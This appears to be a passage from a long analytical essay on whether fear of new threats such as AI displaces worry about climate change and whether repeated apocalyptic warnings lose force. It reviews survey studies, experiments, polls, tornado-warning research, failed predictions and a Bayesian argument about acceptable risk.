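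COVID-19 was a better test because it arrived suddenly, frightened people for reasons that had little to do with the climate, and came when several teams already had surveys running. Evensen and colleagues had questioned British adults in April 2019, and they questioned 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was had not changed significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average had fallen by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Most of the answers about whether climate change was real had moved very slightly towards accepting it. People divided almost evenly, 43% to 42%, on whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger future threat to the UK, but for the world as a whole they chose climate change by 55% to 33%.

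These questions were about beliefs, and a person can believe a problem is serious without worrying about it. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) asked about worry more directly in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*. They compared how worried 7,998 Norwegians said they were about climate change in January 2020 and again in January 2021, and found a small fall. In the full samples, which include people who answered only once, the average fell from 3.48 to 3.39 out of 5.

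Fear of infection doesn't seem to have caused that year's fall in worry about the climate in Norway. Among the 2,065 people who also answered questions about the virus, those who were more afraid of infection had not lost more of their worry about the climate. Norwegians born in 1980 or later showed no significant fall, though they were about as worried about the virus as most older Norwegians. The cause was perhaps the economy or a shortage of climate news. However, Norway had few deaths and most people there were not very frightened for themselves, so the virus may never have come close to exhausting their capacity for worry.

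Weber helped conduct the most thorough test. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. A poster of their early results, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As COVID-19 drew more attention, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. When people became more worried about the virus, they tended to become more worried about the climate too. Some people saw the two threats as related, but that did not fully explain the pattern.

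Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber had strong reason to want evidence for a finite pool of worry, which makes this conclusion easier to believe. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite a study by Stefkovics and others that found concern about the climate rose across a large group of European countries during the pandemic.

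### Why tweets and surveys disagree

Studies of social media seem to support the idea of a finite pool of worry. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, counted about 8 million tweets mentioning climate change in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), the fall continued in 2021 even though Twitter had gained users and there were more hurricanes and wildfires. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (2022), Spisak, State and colleagues examined every link Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate links fell by 80% in spring 2020, recovered briefly during that autumn's record wildfires and then dropped again.

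Nobody disputes the falling counts, which are evidence about attention. Smirnov and Hsieh also found that as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, the remaining climate tweets contained less fear and anger, which they took as evidence that worry had fallen too. A later study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), applied three standard lists of emotional words to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It found the same pattern, strongest in 2020 and weaker in each of the next two years.

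Evensen and colleagues found both results in the same country at the same time, so differences in country or timing cannot fully explain the disagreement. Answers to their survey barely changed, while the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

The most likely reason is that tweets and surveys measure different things. An interviewer asks people how they feel about climate change, so surveys record worries that people weren't thinking about until they were asked. People tweet about climate change only if they think of it unprompted and choose it over other subjects, and in the spring of 2020 the pandemic gave them much else to write about.

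The loss of fearful language is harder to explain, but it could reflect a change in who is tweeting rather than in how anyone feels. Suppose 60 frightened members of the public and 40 calm specialists each post one tweet about the climate. If half of the frightened people switch to tweeting about the virus, the frightened share of climate tweets falls from 60% to 43% (30 of 70), and fearful words would become less common even though nobody had become less afraid.

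Timing might also matter, because daily tweets can reveal a week-long dip that surveys a year apart would miss. If Linville and Fischer were right that people's capacity to cope refills, dips should be short. But Sisco and colleagues surveyed people throughout the first months of the pandemic and found that worry about the climate rose with worry about the virus.

Surveys can also mislead because people can answer out of habit. Somebody who has called climate change very serious for ten years may go on saying so without feeling much. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. This might be true, but it is also a convenient way to save the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, because it is very hard to test for a limit if some worries are never displaced.

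### Worry in wartime

War should be a strong test of whether one threat displaces worry about another. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians conducted in September and October 2023. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely, rating its effect 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Of this group, 56% were highly worried about suffering bad weather linked to climate change within three years, compared with 44% of those who rated the war's effect 5 or below.

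Błaszczyk and Dyczek found that the hardest-hit group had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low worry (95% confidence interval 1.80 to 3.08), after adjusting for age, gender, region and whether people lived in a town. They describe these people as 2.35 times more "likely" to be highly worried, but this treats odds as probabilities, and the difference between 56% and 44% is much smaller.

Worry also didn't climb steadily with the effects of the war. Among people who put those effects at 6 to 9, only 40% were highly worried about the weather. One explanation is that some people choose the strongest answer to every question, which puts them in both the "changed completely" group and the "very worried" group. Others may have been thinking of the war's damage to the environment. A single survey can't show whether anyone's worry changed, and the article has at least one error, since its text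 says that younger Ukrainians worried more but its table shows the opposite. Still, the people the war had hurt most were the most worried about the weather, which is the opposite of what we would expect if war used up people's worry.

A few experiments find that one threat can displace another, but they measure support for policies rather than worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite one by Genschel and others, in which Europeans gave less support to climate policies after a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after a message about the climate alone. In Germany, by contrast, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine had not made people less willing to support climate action. *Credible Threat*, by Ann Bostrom and others, reports an online survey of Americans about COVID-19 and climate change. Gregersen and colleagues summarise the result as a tendency to favour policies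 against whichever threat people were focusing on. Bostrom's team read this as a sign that worry is limited, but focusing on a threat may be better described as attention.

### Skynet and the mole-rat

Nobody seems to have repeated the pandemic studies with AI as the new threat. The best-developed argument that fear of AI reduces worry about climate change is a philosophical one, by Agar and Vilaça (2025) in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*.

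Agar and Vilaça argue that threats, like people and some animals, can have charisma. They take the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to people whom others treat as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. Among endangered animals, people care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat. In their view, superintelligent AI has charisma like the tiger, largely because of Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Climate change, like the mole-rat, lacks it, because to people in rich countries it seems to consist mostly of bad weather and bumpy flights.

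They then distinguish two kinds of reason for worrying more about a threat. An intrinsic reason is new evidence, such as a scientific report that warming is doing damage faster than expected. An extrinsic reason, such as a well-made film, increases worry without providing new evidence. They think ChatGPT gave people some intrinsic reason to worry about AI, but that stories like *Terminator* account for part of the increase. Because the pool of worry is finite, the excess worry about AI must reduce worry about something else, and they fear that this is climate change.

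The distinction between the two kinds of reason is good and applies to every threat on the list, but the last step of the argument is weak. To show that worry is finite, Agar and Vilaça quote a sentence from a 2010 article by Elke Weber, but the sentence is about attention, which she calls "small and very finite". They don't discuss the pandemic studies, including the one in which Weber and her colleagues found that worry had not behaved this way. American opinion doesn't obviously fit their account either. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, nearly two-thirds of Americans said in late 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, that they were at least somewhat worried about global warming, and about the same share said so in 2025.

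Agar and Vilaça also acknowledge that they have not tried to estimate how much worry AI deserves. Without that estimate, they can argue that people fear AI partly for bad reasons, but not that people fear it too much. A film can also push worry in the right direction. They accept a referee's point that *The Day After Tomorrow* helped people take climate change seriously, though climate scientists would not treat it as a forecast.

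Their argument is stronger if "attention" replaces "worry" throughout. They complain that Skynet comes up whenever a journalist interviews a technology visionary, and displaces questions about lost jobs and AI's energy use. An interview has a fixed length, so time spent on one topic does leave less for the others.

### Extinction and the harms AI does now

That complaint belongs to an older dispute among people who all think AI is dangerous. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that fears about a distant future could draw effort away from the effects of AI systems already in use. The dispute intensified after the one-sentence statement of May 2023. *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, and Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* for attention to real harms, including biased decisions, faked pornography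 and misinformation, over "end-of-humanity hype". Some critics add that talk of extinction benefits technology companies by directing attention to hypothetical future systems and away from the products they sell today.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

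The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large.

| What people rated | Study 1, February 2024 | Study 2, May 2024 | Study 3, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
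| AI's capacity to cause existential risks (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

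If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the lower four rows should be negative, but only one figure is. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger study a month later did not find the effect. In Study 1, the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, which resembles the spread of worry that Sisco and colleagues found.

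People consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. Hardly anyone can think that human extinction would matter about as much as biased software. The ten-point scale was probably too short to show the difference, since someone who gives job losses a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people dismiss AI's present harms. They don't measure the effect of years of such headlines, and because the control group read nothing, it is hard to separate the effect of extinction stories from that of reading about AI at all. Participants rated their beliefs about AI, which are only a rough guide to how worried they were. The results also compare some harms from AI with others, rather than with other threats. Hoes and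 Gilardi list the importance of other social issues among their measures, but the article doesn't report whether reading about AI changed it, so their work doesn't test Agar and Vilaça's claim about climate change.

Most critics were also less concerned about the public than about editors and politicians, who do have to ration their attention. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarming coverage of AI often echoes the extinction narrative. This shows that newspapers give space to extinction, but not that the space would otherwise have gone to biased algorithms, since it might have gone to a subject unrelated to AI. In December 2023 Erich Grunewald, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for signs of distraction in web searches, in the social media followings of prominent critics and in donations to groups that work on present harms.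 He found none, though only seven months had passed since the statement.

The record on policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed discrimination in housing and hiring as well as dangerous new models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted the following year, mostly regulates existing uses of AI, such as social scoring and the screening of job applicants. But the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced models. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups signed an open letter protesting that the summit had pushed aside the people AI was already affecting.

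The critics had a stronger case about Bletchley than about the public, because two days of meetings can cover only a limited number of topics. Legislators can address more issues, and some measures serve both causes. Requiring companies to test their models and report accidents, for example, would help against both bias and loss of control. Talk of extinction may still have displaced other concerns from the laws, since nobody knows what they would have contained without it.

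### What polls can rank

Polls that cover AI, climate change, pandemics and war together are rarer than polls about each, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about various possible causes of human extinction, one at a time. Some 46% were concerned about AI, 66% about nuclear weapons, and just over half about each of pandemics and climate change. In the same month Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. About 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

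Both polls could be right, because someone who fears nuclear war most and AI almost as much would count towards the figure for AI in YouGov's poll but not in the other. A question that allows only one answer creates a finite pool by design, whether or not people's capacity for worry is limited. Questions that let people rate each threat separately are therefore better for testing whether fear of AI has displaced other fears. YouGov's figure for AI was 43% in mid-2025, so by that measure two years of dramatic progress in AI had not made Americans more afraid that it would cause extinction, let alone displaced their other fears.

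Pollsters also limit the results by choosing which threats to ask about. In the spring of 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries which of five things were major threats to their country. In the median country, 72% named false information online, 70% the global economy, 69% terrorism, 67% climate change and 60% infectious disease. The choices did not include AI or war between countries.

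The World Economic Forum includes all of them in the survey for its *Global Risks Report*, which asks experts and leaders rather than the public. In the 2026 edition, "adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th for severity over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. Extreme weather rose from fourth to first. The same people gave both rankings, so AI's 25-place rise doesn't reflect one worry replacing another. They expect the harm from AI to come later.

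Surveys of young people in Britain show a similar contrast. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (Ogunbode, Player and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which three in five people aged 8 to 16 worried about how climate change would affect their lives. It also describes a 2025 poll that asked 2,307 people aged 16 to 29 what made them feel nervous, anxious or on edge. Climate change and the environment came last of 13 issues, behind money, work and job security. The two surveys covered different age groups, but they also asked different questions, and a 20-year-old can expect climate change to affect her life while feeling more anxious about paying the rent.

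### The same worriers, or different ones

A steady national average might hide differences between people, with some worrying about the climate, others about AI and others about war. That would easily explain the negative correlations among the Argentine farmers, and why some campaigns never seem to take supporters from one another.

Most of the evidence suggests that people who worry more about one threat also worry more about others, rather than less. Ogunbode and colleagues reanalysed data that Vercammen and others had collected from 539 young British adults. Those who often worried about climate change also worried more often about the economy, politics, COVID-19 and their relationships. Climate change outweighed the other worries for only 13.8%. The forecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament followed much the same pattern.

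People may have less capacity for action than for worry. Weber described a "single action bias", in which people take one action against a danger and then stop, apparently because it relieves their worry. Farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s changed how they grew crops, changed how they sold them, or lobbied the government, but hardly any did more than one. If the same thing happens across threats, somebody who has signed a petition about AI might feel excused from joining a climate march. That is a guess, since each of Weber's examples involves a single danger.

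Agar and Vilaça point out that a division of labour can be healthy. In a world of 8.1 billion people, a cancer researcher can leave the climate to others, provided enough others take it up. But few people take up a cause. In Evensen and colleagues' survey, only 3% of people said that they or a family member had joined the youth climate strikes, and 3% said the same of the Extinction Rebellion protests. In a poll of 2,000 people, 3% is 60 respondents. If a third of them switched from climate campaigning to AI campaigning, 20 answers would change, and the national figures for worry would look the same.

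## Whether repeated warnings lose their force

Even if a new threat does not push out an old one, people who have heard many warnings may respond less to each. Il Foglio's *No sooner have you prepared for one apocalypse than another one arrives* (2026) describes something like this. After a summer of reading that the heat would kill everyone, the columnist felt "a numbing of the will". Then the weather cooled, and people who had left AI companies began warning of a different apocalypse. But the columnist also reports a new bout of anxiety about AI, which would be unexpected in someone worn out by warnings.

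### Bored with the environment

The American economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that public attention to many domestic problems passes through five stages. At first only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alerts the public, and people are both frightened and confident that somebody can fix the problem. In the third stage they realise that fixing it would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes it, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, others find the subject threatening and suppress it, and others get bored. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

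In Downs's account, people lose interest in a problem mainly because they learn what a solution would cost and because a newer problem comes along. This is not quite habituation, in which a response fades because the same thing keeps happening. Downs also expected a problem that had been through the cycle to get more attention, on average, than it did before the public discovered it, partly because the agencies created to deal with it would survive.

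He thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. Climate change fits this description fairly well in rich countries. AI meets the second condition but not the third, because it is exciting. Extinction would hurt everyone, but nobody is suffering from it yet, so it may lose public attention in much the same way as a problem that hurts only a minority.

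Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Peters and Hogwood reported that in five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. That figure is less solid than it looks, because one of the five, education, peaked in the final decade of the data according to their own table, so there was no later activity to measure. They left out housing, where activity was no higher after the peak. Government agencies can also outlast public interest by decades.

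Polls give more direct evidence. According to Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, people mostly stopped naming pollution among the country's biggest problems within about a decade, but their support for protecting the environment held up.

### Apocalypse fatigue

The signs of boredom looked stronger in 2008. *All the leaves are brown*, in the Claremont Review of Books, reports that magazine publishers said their special "green" issues for Earth Day sold worse on newsstands than any others that year. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who believed the world was warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 56% in October 2009.

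Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, two critics of the environmental movement, noted in their online essay *Apocalypse fatigue* (Common Dreams, 2009) that the fall in belief in warming had started before the financial crisis. Belief was 79% in July 2006, and the share of Americans who told Gallup that the news exaggerated the problem rose from 30% to 35% over the next two years.

Nordhaus and Shellenberger thought most Americans had never paid much attention to climate change, although the essay's title suggests they had heard too many warnings. It seemed distant and had no obvious villain. Calls to transform the American way of life also offended people who wanted to think well of the existing order, and many of them responded by doubting the science. If that is right, an apocalyptic message would fail with these people the first time they heard it.

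The fall also didn't last. Nordhaus and Shellenberger themselves wrote that about two-thirds of Americans had believed in global warming for most of the previous twenty years. In July 2025, after 16 more years of warnings, the figure in a Yale report was 69%. A single figure can't show a decline, though *The Welcome Demise of Climate Change Catastrophism* (Hammer, 2025) cites the report as a sign that dread is weakening. Pew and Yale may word their questions differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, if people had steadily become used to the warnings, belief should have fallen over a long period, but it ended up about where it was.

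People can believe the climate is warming and still distrust those who warn about it. Brookings' *The challenging politics of climate change* reports that between a third and almost half of Americans have told Gallup that people exaggerate the seriousness of warming. Anyone who says the latest warning is also exaggerated therefore has a large audience.

### What frightening messages do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since at least 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions to them. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists these as not paying attention, turning on the messenger, and avoiding or playing down the threat. All three would look like fatigue to a campaigner, but each can occur after a single warning.

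However, Dolores Albarracín and her colleagues combined experiments from 1962 to 2014, with more than 27,000 participants, and found that frightening messages do change people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction. The average effect was a little under 0.3 standard deviations, so a typical person who received a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. In *There is something to fear* (University of Illinois, 2015), Albarracín said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which such messages backfired.

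*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which critics argue that fear provokes defensive reactions and changes behaviour only in rare cases. There is less evidence on behaviour than on attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study the frightening message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

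These experiments mostly compare one frightening message with a milder one or none, so they measure the effect of a single warning, not of repeated ones. In 1979 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty isolated the effect of repetition by having students hear a message one, three or five times, but they used an ordinary persuasive message. Agreement rose at first and then fell. The best-known studies of climate and AI messages do not vary repetition in this way.

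Even a clear result for one repeated warning would not show how people respond to a series of different threats. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". If he is right, people might get used to nuclear weapons and still fear AI, and each new threat would renew their concern.

### Sirens and shelters

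Tornado warnings offer a good natural test of whether repeated warnings lose their force, because some Americans hear them often and about 75% are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither the local share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

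Tornado death tolls suggest that warnings do lose force after repeated false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

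The death tolls deserve more weight than people's accounts of what they did when a siren sounded, because people may misreport their actions. But places with many false alarms may differ in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how quickly a forecaster can confirm a tornado at night. Simmons and Sutter measured the share of warnings that were false, so their result concerns lost trust rather than weariness. The only direct evidence here on the number of warnings is from Lim and colleagues, who found no effect.

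Extinction warnings are harder to test against experience than local disaster warnings. Someone who ignores a siren will eventually see a flattened town on the news, but no one has seen an extinction warning come true, so audiences have experienced only apparent false alarms. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends transparency to reduce scepticism, which for extinction would mean explaining why nothing has happened yet.

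### The weakest message about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

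The summary says existential risk came last "across all demographics", which overstates the result. It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also measures only relative appeal, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public against AI's risks, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But they were looking for the most effective campaign, not testing a theory of fatigue.

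Their explanations have little to do with fatigue either. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers they haven't experienced. Each of these would weaken even a first warning. They also report that concern about losing control of AI has stayed at around 60% in various polls. If repetition were wearing people out, that figure should have fallen. The test is good evidence that extinction is a weak theme for a petition, but it cannot show whether the theme was ever stronger.

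### Friday 13 November 2026

Warnings may also lose force because earlier ones turned out to be wrong. Heinz von Foerster's prediction of infinite population is an unusually clear example because it came with a formula and a date. He and his colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of past population:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, but on this curve each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so an unlimited number of them fit into a limited period.

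| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For thirty years the real population was slightly above the doomsday curve. A sceptic who checked in 1990 would have found the forecast holding up well, even though the growth rate had been falling since the 1960s as people had fewer children. The curve's fit to past data, and even to the next few decades, did not prove that it described what was driving growth.

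Von Foerster was partly joking, but Paul Ehrlich was serious. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s regardless of any crash programmes. Famines that decade killed far fewer. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests, and birth rates fell. Ehrlich can't claim his warning prevented the disaster, because he had said it was too late to prevent it.

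### Ten failures and the eleventh warning

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues for a general suspicion of apocalyptic predictions. People have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and now they expect AI to do it, but civilisation is still here. The essay argues that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply. It traces the first popular one to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West feared that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. It also concedes that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

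How much should a run of failures count? Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that one such warning in 10 comes true and that only one in 1,000 does. She would give the next warning a chance of about 5%. Then ten warnings in a row fail. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, if one in 10 comes true, and 0.999¹⁰, or 99%, if one in 1,000 does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the higher rate is the right one falls from 50% to

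0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.99) ≈ 26%,

and the chance she should give the eleventh warning falls to

0.26 × 10% + 0.74 × 0.1% ≈ 2.7%.

Ten failures have roughly halved her estimate, which makes her sensibly suspicious but far from dismissive. Evidence about the particular threat can easily outweigh those failures. If she then finds evidence that is ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, her estimate rises to about 22%.

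The calculation also treats all warnings as if they came from one source with one rate of success. The grey goo alarm, which its own author largely withdrew, reveals something about how people imagine new machines but almost nothing about whether engineers can control AI. The weapons fears of the 1920s and 1930s were partly right. Palladium credits some of the writers with foreseeing the bombing of cities, though civilisation survived it.

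### Warnings that people heeded

Some warnings prevent the disasters they describe. Suppose one of the ten warnings in the example would have come true if everyone had ignored it. Counting that warning as correct rather than false raises the chance that the eleventh will come true, if people ignore it, from 2.7% to almost 10%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how someone classifies a few cases.

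The ozone layer is the clearest example of a warning that governments acted on. In 1985, scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. A NASA team led by Paul Newman later simulated continued use of those chemicals and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. That loss would have caused a great deal of skin cancer and crop damage, though probably not extinction.

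The "millennium bug", or Y2K, is more disputed. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong when the date came. Sceptics point out that countries that had prepared less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old software and received corrected versions of foreign products, and that programmers found many real faults before the date. The warning that important systems would malfunction was probably right, but the warning that society might break down probably wasn't, since the countries that prepared least should then have suffered most.

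The Hindustan Times also credits the pandemic models that led governments to order lockdowns with helping to prevent the worst outcomes they predicted. That may be true, but a forecaster with a bad model would say the same. A claim of prevention is convincing when there is independent evidence of what would have happened otherwise, as there is for ozone.

### Nobody left to keep count

If an earlier warning of extinction had come true, nobody would have survived to record it. Anyone who looks back therefore sees only failed warnings, whether or not extinction was likely. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow". On this view the ten failures are no evidence of how likely extinction was, because any living observer was certain to see them.

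Some philosophers find this unconvincing. Someone who survives ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette has good reason to suspect that the gun was empty, even though a dead player could not have concluded anything. Similarly, a person in 1960 could have predicted a 35% chance of surviving ten warnings under one hypothesis and a 99% chance under the other, and her survival would favour the second. Philosophers have not settled how to reason about evidence that only survivors can see.

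This matters little here, because many of the failed warnings were about disasters that would have left plenty of witnesses, such as the starvation of hundreds of millions of people. And if the world were full of dangers capable of killing everybody, some of them should have killed a few billion people and left survivors who noticed, but that has never happened.

### Pinker's budget

Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* that long lists of threats do harm even when some of the threats are real, because humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower, and anxiety". He considered climate change and nuclear war clear dangers that would take great effort to solve, and thought that listing them beside exotic scenarios of tiny or unknown probability made them seem less urgent. He also feared that people who think humanity is doomed would see no reason to give anything up for the future.

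Pinker's complaints about dilution and resignation need different evidence. People who take the whole list of risks lightly may show dilution, but they have to believe the warnings to become resigned. His argument is stronger for money and researchers' time than for anxiety, since the pandemic studies found little sign that one worry displaces another.

Risk researchers reply that their work presupposes hope, since there would be no point in studying how humanity might end if nobody could do anything about it. Toby Ord, for example, describes a goal he calls existential security, a future in which people have made the risk low and keep it low. This is a good answer to the charge that the researchers are fatalists, but Pinker was concerned about their audience, who may remember the odds of catastrophe but not the goal of reducing them.

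Some people seem to feel hopeful and resigned at once. In a survey of 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, published in 2015, Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley found that 24% put the chance of human extinction within a century at 50% or higher. Of all respondents, 48% agreed that the future looked so grim that they should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. But 78% agreed that people need to transform their way of life to create a better future, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both statements.

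*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes the extended parallel process model, a theory in health psychology of when fear leads to resignation. In this model, people judge how serious a threat is and whether they can do anything effective about it. People who see a serious threat try to reduce the danger if they also see a workable response, and otherwise try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message. A vaccine campaign can direct people to a clinic, but a warning about superintelligence usually has no comparable action to recommend. This might explain a weak response better than the number of previous warnings does.

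Experiments on climate messages give this theory some support. In small samples, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that an alarming article with a hopeless ending made people who believe the world is fair more sceptical about warming, while one that ended with possible solutions did not. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger test, which compared 11 kinds of message among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts about the climate raised the proportion of people willing to share information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other message. But people who read them did less of a tedious task that paid for planting real trees.

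That pattern is close to what Pinker feared, since alarm spread while effort fell. But the evidence covers only one threat, not a long list, and only a few minutes of work. People may also have made less effort because the gloomy message put them in a bad mood, not because they lost hope.

### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the greater danger is that people will dismiss a warning too easily. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes the *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He compares the burden of proof to that in an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

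Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* as a cautionary example. Engineers warned that cold weather might make its rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them, and the seven people on board died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Price suggests that an acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the whole species would be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million.

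The usual rule behind such arguments is that a precaution is worth taking if

probability of the disaster × loss if it happens > cost of the precaution.

Suppose a disaster would kall all 8 billion people, and society is willing to pay $1 million to save a life. The loss would be $8 quadrillion. Spending $80 billion to remove the danger completely would be worthwhile if the probability of the disaster were above 1 in 100,000. Few precautions remove a danger completely, and if the same money removed only a hundredth of it, the probability would have to be above 1 in 1,000.

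Nearly everything on the list can pass a test like this. Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics are far above the threshold of 1 in 1,000, and his estimate for climate change equals it. Even nanotechnology, at the 1 in 10,000 that Pamlin and Armstrong used as a placeholder, would pass if the precaution were fully effective. An invented threat to trillions of future people can pass with almost no evidence, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

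Price accepts this objection as reasonable. His answer is to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and he adds that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Relying on expertise rules out invented threats, but most of the threats on the list have real experts warning about them. The experts' figures for AI also depend partly on the wording of the question.

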